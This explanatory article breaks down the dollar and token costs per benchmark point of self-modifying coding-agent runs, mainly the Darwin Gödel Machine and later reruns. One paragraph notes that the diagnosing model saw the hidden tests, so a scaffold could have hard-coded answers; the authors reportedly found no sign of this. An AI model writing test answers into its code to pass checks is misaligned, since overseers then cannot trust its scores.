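# Compute and dollar cost per benchmark gain in archive-based self-improvement runs

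## How an archive-based self-improvement run works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program that improves an AI coding agent by having the agent rewrite its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the usable ones in an archive, from which it picks the starting points for further rewriting. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that one run raised an agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000 in language model fees.

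In its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, credits self-modification with speeding up the search. The company also writes that DGMs improve more when they get more compute. Both may well be true, but a single run cannot separate the two effects. The control run without self-modification scored lower, but it also cost less than half as much, so it doesn't show whether spending the same amount without self-modification would have produced the same improvement.

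The DGM is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic AI systems. For instance, whether a new search tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's underlying model learned to use tools. The DGM instead tries a change and measures the result, and every measurement costs money.

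### Agents, scaffolds and tokens

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it responds to one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An agent is a model plus the code that lets it act. This code, called the scaffold, writes the prompts, runs the commands the model outputs, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. Some engineers say "harness" instead, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably.

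A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with the worst scaffold to 28.3% with the best.

The DGM rewrites only the scaffold. Its models are frozen, meaning their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the initial agent simple. On SWE-bench, the agent is Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, released in October 2024, with one prompt and two tools: a Bash tool for running commands and an edit tool that can only show or overwrite whole files.

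Companies sell access to such models through an API, an interface for other programs, and charge by the token. A token is about four characters of English text, or three-quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes, have separate prices. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for the unseen reasoning tokens as output. Anthropic priced both the original and upgraded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

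At those list prices, 100,000 tokens works out to $0.30 if all of them are input and $1.50 if all are output. The model retains no information between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the history of the attempt at every step, and input tokens accumulate in each of the thousands of attempts in a DGM run. When Anthropic tested the upgraded model on SWE-bench Verified, many successful attempts took hundreds of steps and more than 100,000 tokens.

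### The two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-screened tasks, each from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. It solves the task only if its edit passes hidden tests, which check that the issue is resolved and that nothing else broke.

Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and unit tests grade the solutions. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the standard rules, which allow the model a second attempt after it has seen the test results. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt.

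The DGM raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain on the full benchmark was therefore 16.5 points, nearly a third less than the 24 points gained on the search tasks. Some shrinkage is expected, because the program picks the winner by its performance on the search tasks, which can partly reflect luck.

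The 50.0% SWE-bench score was measured on the 200 tasks used in the search, which come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. A count of the task list that Zhang and colleagues published gives 153 tasks from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. It is unclear how much the gain would shrink on all 500 tasks.

With the same model, Anthropic's engineers scored 49% on the full 500 tasks using a simple prompt, a Bash tool and an edit tool. On the DGM's 200 tasks, OpenHands, an open-source agent running on that model, scored 51.0%. So the run improved a weak scaffold to about the level that engineers had already reached. One of its discoveries was an edit tool that replaces a given string, where the initial tool overwrote the whole file. Anthropic's scaffold already included this kind of edit tool.

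Scores around 50% are no longer near the top. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best result at 80.9% and announced that the company would stop reporting the benchmark. Its reviewers had found faulty tests or task descriptions in 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks, and every leading model it examined had some of the problems or solutions in its training data. Such exposure matters less for the DGM's gain than for its final score, because the model is the same before and after the run and the starting score of 20.0% already includes any advantage from its training.

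### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent. Any agent in the archive with a score below 100% can become one. The program gives each agent a weight:

weight = [1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + number of working children)]

The score runs from 0 to 1, and an agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor in the weight is an S-shaped curve that gives higher scores more weight, with a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness set by the constant 10 (λ in the paper). The second factor shrinks as an agent accumulates children that work, which steers the search towards agents it has explored little.

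Under this formula, a hypothetical agent that scores 20% and has no working children has a first factor of about 0.047 and a second factor of 1, so its weight is 0.047. A hypothetical agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so it is about twice as likely to become the next parent. With no working children, it would be more than ten times as likely. The weaker agent becomes the more likely choice once the stronger one has ten working children, though no agent's chance ever falls to zero.

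The archive keeps weak agents because a change that lowers the score can still help a later change raise it. This happened twice in the SWE-bench run, at iterations 4 and 56, when the new agent scored below its parent but became an ancestor of the final best agent.

Once the program has chosen a parent, a second model looks for something to improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, because they found it better at reasoning than the alternatives of the time. The model receives the parent's code and, for a task the parent failed, the log of the attempt, the issue, the faulty edit, and the hidden tests with their results. The prompt asks for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as an issue for a software engineer.

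Showing the hidden tests to o1 is a potential weakness, because a proposal could write answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The prompt also forbids changes that serve only a particular project.

The parent then implements the proposal as it would any other coding task, except that it edits a copy of its own scaffold. The edited copy is the child. In the SWE-bench run, the children gained, among other things, the ability to view a file by line numbers, a check that rejects edits that are empty or touch only test files, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

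The argument for letting the parent rewrite the scaffold itself is that this is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. If it is false, later agents are no better at producing improvements than the initial agent, so the initial agent could make every modification just as well.

Finally, the program tests the child on benchmark tasks. A child that runs and can still edit code is a working agent and enters the archive with its score, whether or not it beats its parent. The program discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children worked, so nearly half of the modifications cost money without adding an agent to the archive.

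The agents can rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, but not this outer loop. The rules for choosing parents and for admission to the archive stay as Zhang and colleagues wrote them.

### Staged testing

An attempt by one agent at one task is a task evaluation, and a run needs a great many of them. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive to test every child on the full benchmark, so they test in stages and spend more on a child only when it looks promising. On SWE-bench the stages are as follows:

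| Stage | Which agents reach it | New tasks | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | every child | 10 | 10 |
| General estimate | children that can still edit code | 50 | 60 |
| Closer measurement | agents above 40% on the 60 tasks and among the archive's top two | 140 | 200 |

The saving is considerable. If 51.3% of 80 children worked, that is 41 children. Suppose that the other 39 stopped after 10 tasks and that all 41 went on to 60. The first two stages then took 39 × 10 + 41 × 60 = 2,850 task evaluations, while testing all 80 children on 200 tasks would have taken 16,000. The third stage adds 140 for each agent that reached it. Even if all 41 had done so, which the top-two rule makes very unlikely, the total would have stayed below 8,600. (All of these are calculations. They leave out the testing of the initial agent and any repeated attempts.)

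Scores from 60 tasks are less precise than scores from 200. The models' output is partly random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. For an agent that solves 40% of such tasks on average, the standard error of the score is about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks and about 3.5 on 200, if the tasks are treated as independent random draws. Most agents in the archive have only the 60-task score, and the program uses it to choose parents, so an agent that scores well by luck will get more children than its ability warrants. Zhang and colleagues took into account the noise they had seen in trial runs when they set the 40% threshold.

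The procedure is shorter on Polyglot, where an agent that solves more than 40% of 10 tasks moves on to a set of 50. The agents attempt these tasks with o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still makes the self-modifications.

### Eighty agents and the cost of a point

The SWE-bench run produced one new agent in each of its 80 iterations, with two iterations running at a time. Over two weeks, that works out to about one new agent every four hours. The models' weights never changed, so any gain from the $22,000 is in the scaffolds' code, above all the best scaffold's.

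Two measures relate a run's cost to its result. The average cost per point is the run's total spending divided by the percentage points that the final agent gained over the initial agent. The marginal cost per point is the spending during a given stage of the run divided by the percentage points it added to the best-so-far score, the highest score of any agent up to then. The two can differ greatly because every child agent costs money, but most do not set a new record.

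## What the money pays for in one run

A DGM run pays for three kinds of model calls: o1's diagnoses of what to improve, the parents' self-modifications, and the task evaluations. The cost of a run is their sum:

cost of a run = iterations × (cost of a diagnosis + cost of a self-modification) + agents tested × average tasks per agent × cost per task

Testing costs grow fastest. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N attempts, as Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, which proposes a search that needs no task evaluations. A DGM iteration has one diagnosis and one self-modification, but up to 200 task evaluations. If a self-modification costs roughly as much as one attempt at a benchmark task, testing should make up most of the cost.

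Zhang and colleagues published enough figures for a rough check. They estimate that the SWE-bench run cost $22,000 and that two control runs cost about $10,000 each. In one control, the fixed-modifier baseline, the unchanged initial agent makes every modification. The other has no archive, so the latest working agent always modifies itself. They also report the share of child agents that worked in each run and the price of 60 task evaluations, which was $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini.

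The paper doesn't give separate prices for diagnosis and self-modification. A diagram of the archive uses colour to show how many tasks each agent attempted, but the paper doesn't state how many agents went on to the 200-task test. It also doesn't specify which agent the $350 refers to, which matters because the better agents cost more to run than the initial one.

### Reconstructing the bill

At $350 for sixty tasks, each task evaluation costs $5.83. At Anthropic's list prices, with no discount for repeated text, that buys about 1.9 million input tokens or 390,000 output tokens. The table applies this price to the DGM run and a control run. All figures below the first row are calculated on the assumptions that every run had 80 iterations, every agent cost $5.83 per task, and every failed child attempted all ten tasks of the basic check.

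| | DGM run | Each control run |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | $22,000 | $10,000 |
| Working agents among 80 children | 41 | 26 |
| 60 tasks for each working agent | $14,350 | $9,100 |
| 10 tasks for each failed child | $2,275 | $3,150 |
| Left for everything else | $5,375 | −$2,250 |

In the DGM run, the 60-task tests of working agents account for about 65% of the total cost. The other $7,650 has to cover the failed children, the 140 additional tasks for promising agents, all the diagnoses and self-modifications, and whatever the later agents cost above $5.83 per task. It may also cover testing the initial agent.

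Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the DGM so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. They estimate that 100 iterations take about 33 million tokens for self-modification alone, or 330,000 per iteration. If the original DGM used as many per iteration, its 80 self-modifications took 26.4 million tokens, which would have cost $79 if all were input and $396 if all were output.

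This is a loose estimate, because the two systems edit different scaffolds and the DGM's costs also included o1's diagnoses. But even at five times the higher figure, diagnosis and self-modification together would have cost about $2,000, or 9% of the run. Task evaluations therefore probably accounted for more than 90% of the cost.

Subtracting $396 for self-modification from the $5,375 in the table leaves about $5,000. At $5.83 per task, extending a test from 60 to 200 tasks costs $817, so the $5,000 would pay for six extensions. It could also be explained by the working agents costing about a third more than $5.83 per task, with no agent taking the longer test. Both probably contributed, since later scaffolds that make several attempts at each task also make more model calls.

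Zhang and colleagues include no cost table in the DGM's code repository, but they link to a folder with the models' output logs from all the experiments in the paper. Sorting these logs into diagnosis, self-modification and testing, and counting the tokens in each, might show how the cost was split. Output tokens would be easier to count than input tokens, which would require reconstructing the history that the scaffold resent at every step. Any discounts would have to come from billing records.

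Testing takes a smaller share of the cost on a cheaper benchmark. A Polyglot task cost about 8 cents, roughly a seventieth of a SWE-bench task. Even if all 80 children had attempted 60 tasks, testing them would have cost about $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the self-modifications, so at the token estimate above these would have cost between $79 and $396, possibly as much as the testing. On these assumptions, a whole Polyglot run cost hundreds of dollars, though Zhang and colleagues give no total.

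In a 100-iteration *Hyperagents* run on two other domains, reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, testing took an estimated 50.6 million tokens and self-modification 33 million, or about 40% of the total. Testing on the third domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, takes only 0.11 million tokens per 100 tasks. These figures imply that if each of 100 children graded 100 solutions, self-modification would take three-quarters of the tokens. Cheaper testing would therefore save a great deal on SWE-bench, but much less on a benchmark with short answers.

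### Working agents as a cost driver

The same method gives an impossible result for the control runs. In each, 26 of the 80 children (32.5%) worked, and testing them on 60 tasks apiece comes to $9,100. Assuming ten tasks for each of the 54 failed children adds $3,150. The total is then $12,250, more than a fifth above the reported $10,000, before counting any self-modification or 200-task tests.

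At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Failed children may have cost much less than ten full tasks. The $900 would allow less than $17 for each, enough for about three tasks. That is believable because a child whose code crashes on starting makes no model calls, and one with a broken edit tool may stop early. Agents in the control runs may also have cost less than $5.83 per task because their scaffolds stayed closer to the simple initial one. If all 2,100 task evaluations in the table's calculation took place, they cost at most $4.76 each on average. Both explanations could be true, and the totals are too rounded to distinguish between them.

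Failures are cheap in this design. The 39 failed children in the DGM run made up nearly half of all children, but testing them cost at most about $2,300, a tenth of the bill. Making self-modification more reliable would raise the bill over a fixed number of iterations, because each additional working agent would be tested on 50 more tasks.

This effect is easy to put into a formula. Leaving aside the 200-task tests and the model calls that produce the child, the expected cost of one iteration is:

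testing cost per iteration = $58 + $292 × share of children that work

The $58 pays for the ten tasks that every child attempts, and the $292 pays for the other 50, which only working children attempt. An iteration costs $153 on average if 32.5% of children work, and $208, or 36% more, if 51.3% do. If failed children cost nothing, the difference would be 58%, because the cost would be proportional to the number of working children.

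The DGM's reported bill was 120% higher than that of the control runs, rather than 36% or 58% higher. Its 15 additional working agents account for less than half of the $12,000 difference, between $4,375 and $5,250. The rest presumably comes from 200-task tests and from agents that cost more per task. Both are also signs that a search is going well, because only high-scoring agents qualify for the longer test and the better agents cost more to run. The total cost per working agent was about $537 in the DGM run and $385 in the control runs.

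The number of iterations is a poor measure of how much a run cost. One run of 80 iterations can cost twice as much as another, and the cheaper run may have cost less partly because more of its agents broke.

### Searches with cheaper tests

Some searches can test a candidate without calling a model. In program evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that solves one particular problem, such as packing circles into a square. The system tests each new version by running it and scoring the result with a script. These systems don't rewrite an agent, so their gains aren't comparable with the DGM's, but they show how little a run costs when the model only writes the candidates.

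Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 such runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four program-evolution systems and covered 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. In total, the runs made 18,400 model calls and used 274.7 million input and 80.3 million output tokens. The medians per run were 134 calls, 1.7 million input and about 536,000 output tokens.

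At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list prices, a run with the median token counts would cost about $13, slightly more than two of the DGM's SWE-bench task evaluations. All 121 runs together would cost about $2,030, less than a tenth of one DGM run. (These are calculations that ignore discounts. The actual bills were different, because the runs used other models, mainly one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.)

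Input token counts still vary widely. The highest for any run was 7.3 million, over four times the median. Runs on contest problems used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as runs on mathematics problems, which Pelleriti and colleagues attribute to the contest problems' much larger starting programs. Even when testing takes no model calls, the model has to read the code it is going to change, so longer code costs more.

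Two older searches fall in between, with tests that need only short model calls. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, in which GPT-4 writes new agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answers the test questions. A run cost about $500 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and about $300 on benchmarks of reading comprehension, mathematics, general knowledge and science. The fixed-modifier baseline in the DGM experiments follows the same approach as Meta Agent Search.

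It isn't clear whether the $300 covers one search or all four, since the search ran separately on each of the four benchmarks. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong et al., 2026) treats it as the total, which would be $75 per benchmark. If each search cost $300, the four together cost $1,200.

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that a system that rewrites its own code cost about $15 to run for 30 rounds of self-improvement on the same four benchmarks. That is a twentieth of the cost of Meta Agent Search if the $300 covers all four benchmarks, and an eightieth if it covers only one. They attribute the saving to faster convergence, because the agent adjusts its direction after each round of feedback. Most of the $15 went on the agent's growing memory of its own history, whereas the main expense in the DGM's SWE-bench run was testing.

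### Dollars, tokens, machine time and elapsed time

The DGM's cost is reported in dollars, which go out of date quickly as prices change. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (the 2026 robotics study) lists DeepSeek V4 at $0.462 per million input tokens on September 24, 2026, and at $0.264 two days later, a fall of 43%. According to an October price list in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs twice as much at peak hours on weekdays as at other times, so a two-week run like the DGM's would include both rates. The same list leaves the cost of sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex blank, because they ran on a subscription.

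Token counts don't change with the price list, but they count all tokens equally, whatever their price. *SelfSearch* (2026), which describes another search for self-improving agents, gives token counts and dollar costs for ten generations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the search used 5.48 million input tokens and cost $6.52. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 36.89 million, nearly seven times as many, but cost less, at $4.03. Both costs exclude the later testing of the agents on benchmarks, which was the largest part of the DGM's cost.

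A total token count also doesn't distinguish new input from cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and charges less to process again. The history that agents resend can be cached. In the robotics study, input tokens outnumbered output tokens more than twenty to one, and most of the input was cached. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a million input tokens cost $5 when new and $0.50 when read from the cache. A report that gives new input, cached input and output separately lets readers recalculate the cost at any later price. Zhang and colleagues report only dollars for the DGM, so readers can't recalculate the $22,000.

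Spending on model calls and token counts both exclude the machines that run the agents' code. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents rebuild AI tools for biology, each attempt cost an average of $10.32 for model calls and $10.74 for rented graphics processors. Counting only the model calls would have missed about half of the $21.06 total, which itself excludes the machine that scored the results.

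The DGM's $22,000 also leaves out the cost of the machines that ran the projects' tests, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the CPU-hours (the number of processors in use times the hours they run). The omission is probably smaller than in ReproBAIT, since software tests don't usually need graphics processors. It can be large elsewhere. In the robot domain of *Hyperagents*, six evaluations take only about 6,000 tokens, but each one trains a simulated robot. CPU-hours, in turn, don't include the model provider's computation.

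Elapsed time doesn't measure how much computation a run used. The DGM took two weeks running two iterations at a time. Running more in parallel could shorten the wait without lowering the bill, although children produced at the same time can't build on one another. Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send. Zhang and colleagues chose o3-mini for the Polyglot runs partly to avoid the limits on Claude, and ran four iterations at a time in those runs.

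## Dollars per percentage point, and why the figure varies

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) proposes a general measure of what improvement costs, called Cost-per-Gain:

Cost-per-Gain = total cost / (performance gain + ε)

Cost-per-Gain divides the cost of a search by the improvement over the initial agent, both measured from the start of the search to a chosen moment. The cost can be money, tokens, time, memory or human effort. A small constant, ε (epsilon), prevents division by zero when an agent has not improved. If cost is in dollars, gain is in percentage points and ε is left out, Cost-per-Gain is the average dollar cost per percentage point gained. A lower value means a more efficient search.

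The DGM's SWE-bench run cost $22,000 and gained 30 points, which is $733 per point. Chance could move this figure a good deal. If the initial and final agents each attempted 200 tasks, and the results behave like independent random draws, the 95% range for the gain is about 21 to 39 points. The cost per point would then lie anywhere between $570 and $1,040, before any allowance for the luck involved in picking the best of some forty agents. (These figures, like all the costs per point below, are calculations from reported costs and scores.)

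Testing on Polyglot cost at most about $400, and the score on the full benchmark rose by 16.5 points, so testing cost at most about $24 per point. Zhang and colleagues don't report the cost of self-modification on Polyglot. Based on the token estimate in *Hyperagents*, it would add $79 to $396, bringing the total to between $29 and $48 per point. Even at $48 per point on Polyglot, a point on SWE-bench cost 15 times as much.

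Each percentage point cost less on Polyglot because its tasks are small, not because the DGM was better at improving agents there. The DGM's gain on Polyglot was little more than half as large as on SWE-bench. *Hyperagents* puts 60 Polyglot tasks at 0.89 million tokens with o3-mini, or about 15,000 tokens per task, against up to 1.9 million for a SWE-bench task. Most Polyglot tasks require a solution in a single file, while a SWE-bench agent first has to find its way around a large project.

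### A rerun for $45

In November 2026, Ren and colleagues published a rerun of the DGM as a comparison for their own method. They used the cheap model DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to modify the agents and to attempt the tasks. The initial agent again had only a Bash tool and a simple editor. The 60 tasks came from 11 projects in SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of changes to real software.

The run made 810 task evaluations, took 43 hours and cost about $45. The score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, so each percentage point cost $1.69, about 430 times less than in the original run. Two repeats reached 85.0% and 88.3%. If they also cost $45 each, they cost $1.80 and $1.59 per point, so variation between repeats explains almost none of the 430-fold difference.

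The rerun cost about 490 times less than the original, a drop that can be split into a lower cost per task evaluation and fewer evaluations. This split treats all the spending in both runs as task evaluations, which is roughly right if testing made up more than 90% of the original bill. Each evaluation then cost $5.83 in the original and 5.6 cents in the rerun, a 105-fold difference. The original's $22,000 would pay for about 3,770 evaluations, 4.7 times the rerun's 810.

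The reported figures allow a finer split:

| | Original run | Rerun | Effect on cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agents | 80 | 25 | 3.2 times lower |
| Task evaluations per new agent | 47 | 32 | 1.46 times lower |
| Tokens per task evaluation | 1.9 million | 3.6 million | 1.84 times higher |
| Average price per million tokens | $3.00 | $0.016 | 193 times lower |

All of these figures are calculated except the original run's 80 agents. The 25 agents come from multiplying the reported 0.58 self-modifications per hour by the length of the run. The original's token figures are calculated as if every token were input billed at Anthropic's full list price. If some were output, the average price was higher and the number of tokens lower. If Anthropic's discount for cached text applied, the average price was lower and the number of tokens higher. The rerun's token figures come from dividing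 its estimated total of 2.9 billion tokens by the number of task evaluations, and its cost by that same total.

Ren and colleagues deliberately kept the rerun short. They gave another search method a budget of 800 task evaluations and counted the DGM's results only up to about the same number. The rerun had less than a third as many agents as an original run. A full run of 80 agents at the same rate would have cost about $144, still about 150 times less than $22,000.

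Token use per task went up, which isn't surprising because it depends on how a particular model behaves in a particular scaffold. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* cites a case in which the SWE-Agent scaffold used 440,000 tokens per task with Qwen3-32B and 8.1 million with GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-32B also solved more of the tasks, 28% compared with 10%.

That leaves the price of a token as the main cause of the fall. *SelfSearch* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. The rerun averaged 1.6 cents per million tokens, about a tenth of the price of new input. If Ren and colleagues paid these prices, at least 91% of their tokens must have been cached input. So the lower list price ($0.15 against $3.00) accounts for a factor of 20, and the discount on cached input accounts for most of the remaining factor of ten.

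If both runs are priced at $3 per million tokens, the rerun's 2.9 billion tokens would have cost $8,700, or $326 per point. The original's $733 per point is only 2.25 times as much. This comparison ignores cache discounts, which would lower the $326 and may already have lowered the $733. By this estimate, nearly all of the 430-fold improvement in cost per point came from cheaper tokens rather than a more productive search.

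### How fast model prices fall

A 193-fold drop in 18 months is far more than the general decline in token prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into three groups by input-token price and fits a trend to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models (under $0.50 per million tokens) and every 1.55 years among mid-tier models (up to $5). Flagship models showed no clear decline. The fits are loose, and the economy trend explains only 19% of the variation in prices.

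At those rates, prices would have fallen by a factor of 2.0 for mid-tier models and 2.6 for economy models over the 18 months between the DGM's publication and the rerun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a mid-tier model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an economy model. Most of the saving therefore came from moving to a cheaper class of model, which was possible because the cheap models had become good enough.

Staying with Claude Sonnet would not have saved money. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, estimated the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly more than the $350 that Zhang and colleagues gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same number cost $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On Polyglot, 60 tasks cost $60 with Sonnet 4.5, $20 with Haiku 4.5 and $5 with o3-mini.

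Token prices don't account for how many tokens a model needs, and reasoning models can need a great many. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the cost of running an entire benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, which would amount to a factor of 11 to 32 over 18 months. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models became larger and reasoned for longer.

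These two trends have opposite effects on the cost of a self-improvement run. Each test will cost much less this year for a team that is content with last year's capability, but may cost more for one that always switches to the strongest model. The estimates are weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that matters most here, because Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points for it, from 19 models. The 105-fold fall in cost per task between the two DGM runs is well above the range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, though the two runs also used different benchmarks.

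### A percentage point has no fixed size

The gain in the denominator is as much of a problem as the cost. Dividing by percentage points treats the step from 20% to 21% as equal to the step from 90% to 91%, although the tasks that remain near the top of a benchmark are usually the hard ones. *Hyperagents* acknowledges this limitation in its own measure of improvement, which also counts gains linearly, regardless of difficulty.

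A common correction is to measure gains in log-odds. The odds of solving a task are the share solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln[score / (1 − score)]

A rise from 45% to 55% adds 0.40 to the log-odds, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 1.21, three times as much. The first rise cuts the agent's failures by less than a fifth, and the second cuts them by two-thirds.

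Gundlach and colleagues apply the same log-odds transformation to benchmark scores. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, and earlier studies had found that they follow an S-shaped curve as training computation grows. On such a curve, each doubling of computation adds about the same amount to the log-odds, but the gain in percentage points varies.

In the original SWE-bench run, the score rose from 20% to 50%, which raised the odds of success fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. In the rerun with DeepSeek, the score rose from 60% to 86.7%, which raised the odds by a factor of 4.3, from 1.5 to 6.5. The gains in log-odds are 1.39 for the original and 1.47 for the rerun, so the rerun improved slightly more on this measure, although it gained fewer percentage points.

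The next table adds two runs. Ren and colleagues also ran the DGM with Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Plus model on the same 60 tasks. Weng and colleagues ran a version of the DGM on SWE-bench for 60 iterations.

| Run | Score | Cost | Cost per point | Gain in log-odds | Cost per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% → 50.0% | $22,000 | $733 | 1.39 | $15,900 |
| Original, full Polyglot (testing only) | 14.2% → 30.7% | up to $400 | up to $24 | 0.98 | up to $410 |
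| Weng and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% → 56.7% | $13,000 | $354 | 1.66 | $7,900 |
| Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek, SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% → 86.7% | $45 | $1.69 | 1.47 | $31 |
| Ren and colleagues, Qwen, SWE-bench Pro | 33.3% → 50.0% | $125 | $7.49 | 0.69 | $180 |

The last two columns and the cost per point are calculations. The starting score in the third row is the one Weng and colleagues give for their own method, on the assumption that both searches began with the same agent.

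Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points matters little for the main comparison, where the cost fell 430-fold per point and about 520-fold per unit of log-odds. It matters more for the comparison between the two models Ren and colleagues used. A point cost 4.4 times as much with Qwen as with DeepSeek, but a unit of log-odds cost 5.9 times as much, because Qwen's gain was in the middle of the scale, where each unit of log-odds adds the most percentage points.

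Log-odds gains still depend on the benchmark's ceiling. The formula assumes that an agent could in principle reach 100%, but some benchmark tasks have faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If only 90% of the tasks in each benchmark were solvable, the gains measured against that ceiling would be 1.48 for the original run and 2.57 for the rerun. The rerun's gain would then be much larger than the original's instead of slightly larger. Nobody knows the exact ceiling, and it affects the result more as scores get closer to it.

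The 100% ceiling on benchmark scores also limits how low the cost per point can go. An agent that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, so a $45 run costs at least about $1.13 per point however good the search is. An agent that starts at 20% can gain up to 80 points. The evidence is mixed on whether weak initial agents make a search look efficient.

With DeepSeek, the DGM started higher than with Qwen and still gained ten points more. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests how much agents improve on business tasks when they learn from examples, found a similar pattern. Of its four models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview had the lowest initial accuracy (43.6%) and the smallest gain (5.2 points), while Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest initial accuracy (50.6%) and gained 16.4 points. A low initial score leaves more room for improvement, but the model also has to be capable enough to improve. These agents did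 not search an archive, and their initial scores were close together, so the result is only suggestive for runs like the DGM's.

A method's cost per percentage point depends on the model it runs on, and changing the model can turn a gain into a loss. *AgentStream* (2026) compared several methods that let agents learn from a stream of tasks, mostly by storing experience. With GPT-5.4, all but one of them lowered performance, and the exception gained 3.2% but raised the cost of a task to 5.8 times the baseline. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method ReasoningBank gained 2.3% and cut the cost of a task by 36%.

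The starting score also matters to a buyer who wants a high score rather than a large gain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ren and colleagues' initial agent solved 64.0% of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before any search. The DGM's best agent of 2025 had solved 50.0% of 200 tasks after a search that cost $22,000. The comparison is rough because the 50 tasks were only a subset of the 200, but the newer model with a bare scaffold seems to have done better than the older model with an expensively improved one.

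Even within a single run, the cost per point depends on which tasks are used to measure the gain. For the same testing bill of up to $400, a Polyglot point cost $17 on the 50 search tasks and $24 on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search three times and found a mean final score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the search tasks, a final score one standard deviation from the mean would change the cost per point by about 9%, whereas switching to the full benchmark raised it by 45%.

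### When the gain disappears on other tasks

Held-out tasks, which play no part in the search, are a harder test of improvement. After the DeepSeek runs, Ren and colleagues froze the DGM's final agents and tested them on 50 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. Their average score was 0.7 points lower than the initial agent's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 points lower on Polyglot. The same agents had gained 26.7 points on the 60 tasks that guided the search.

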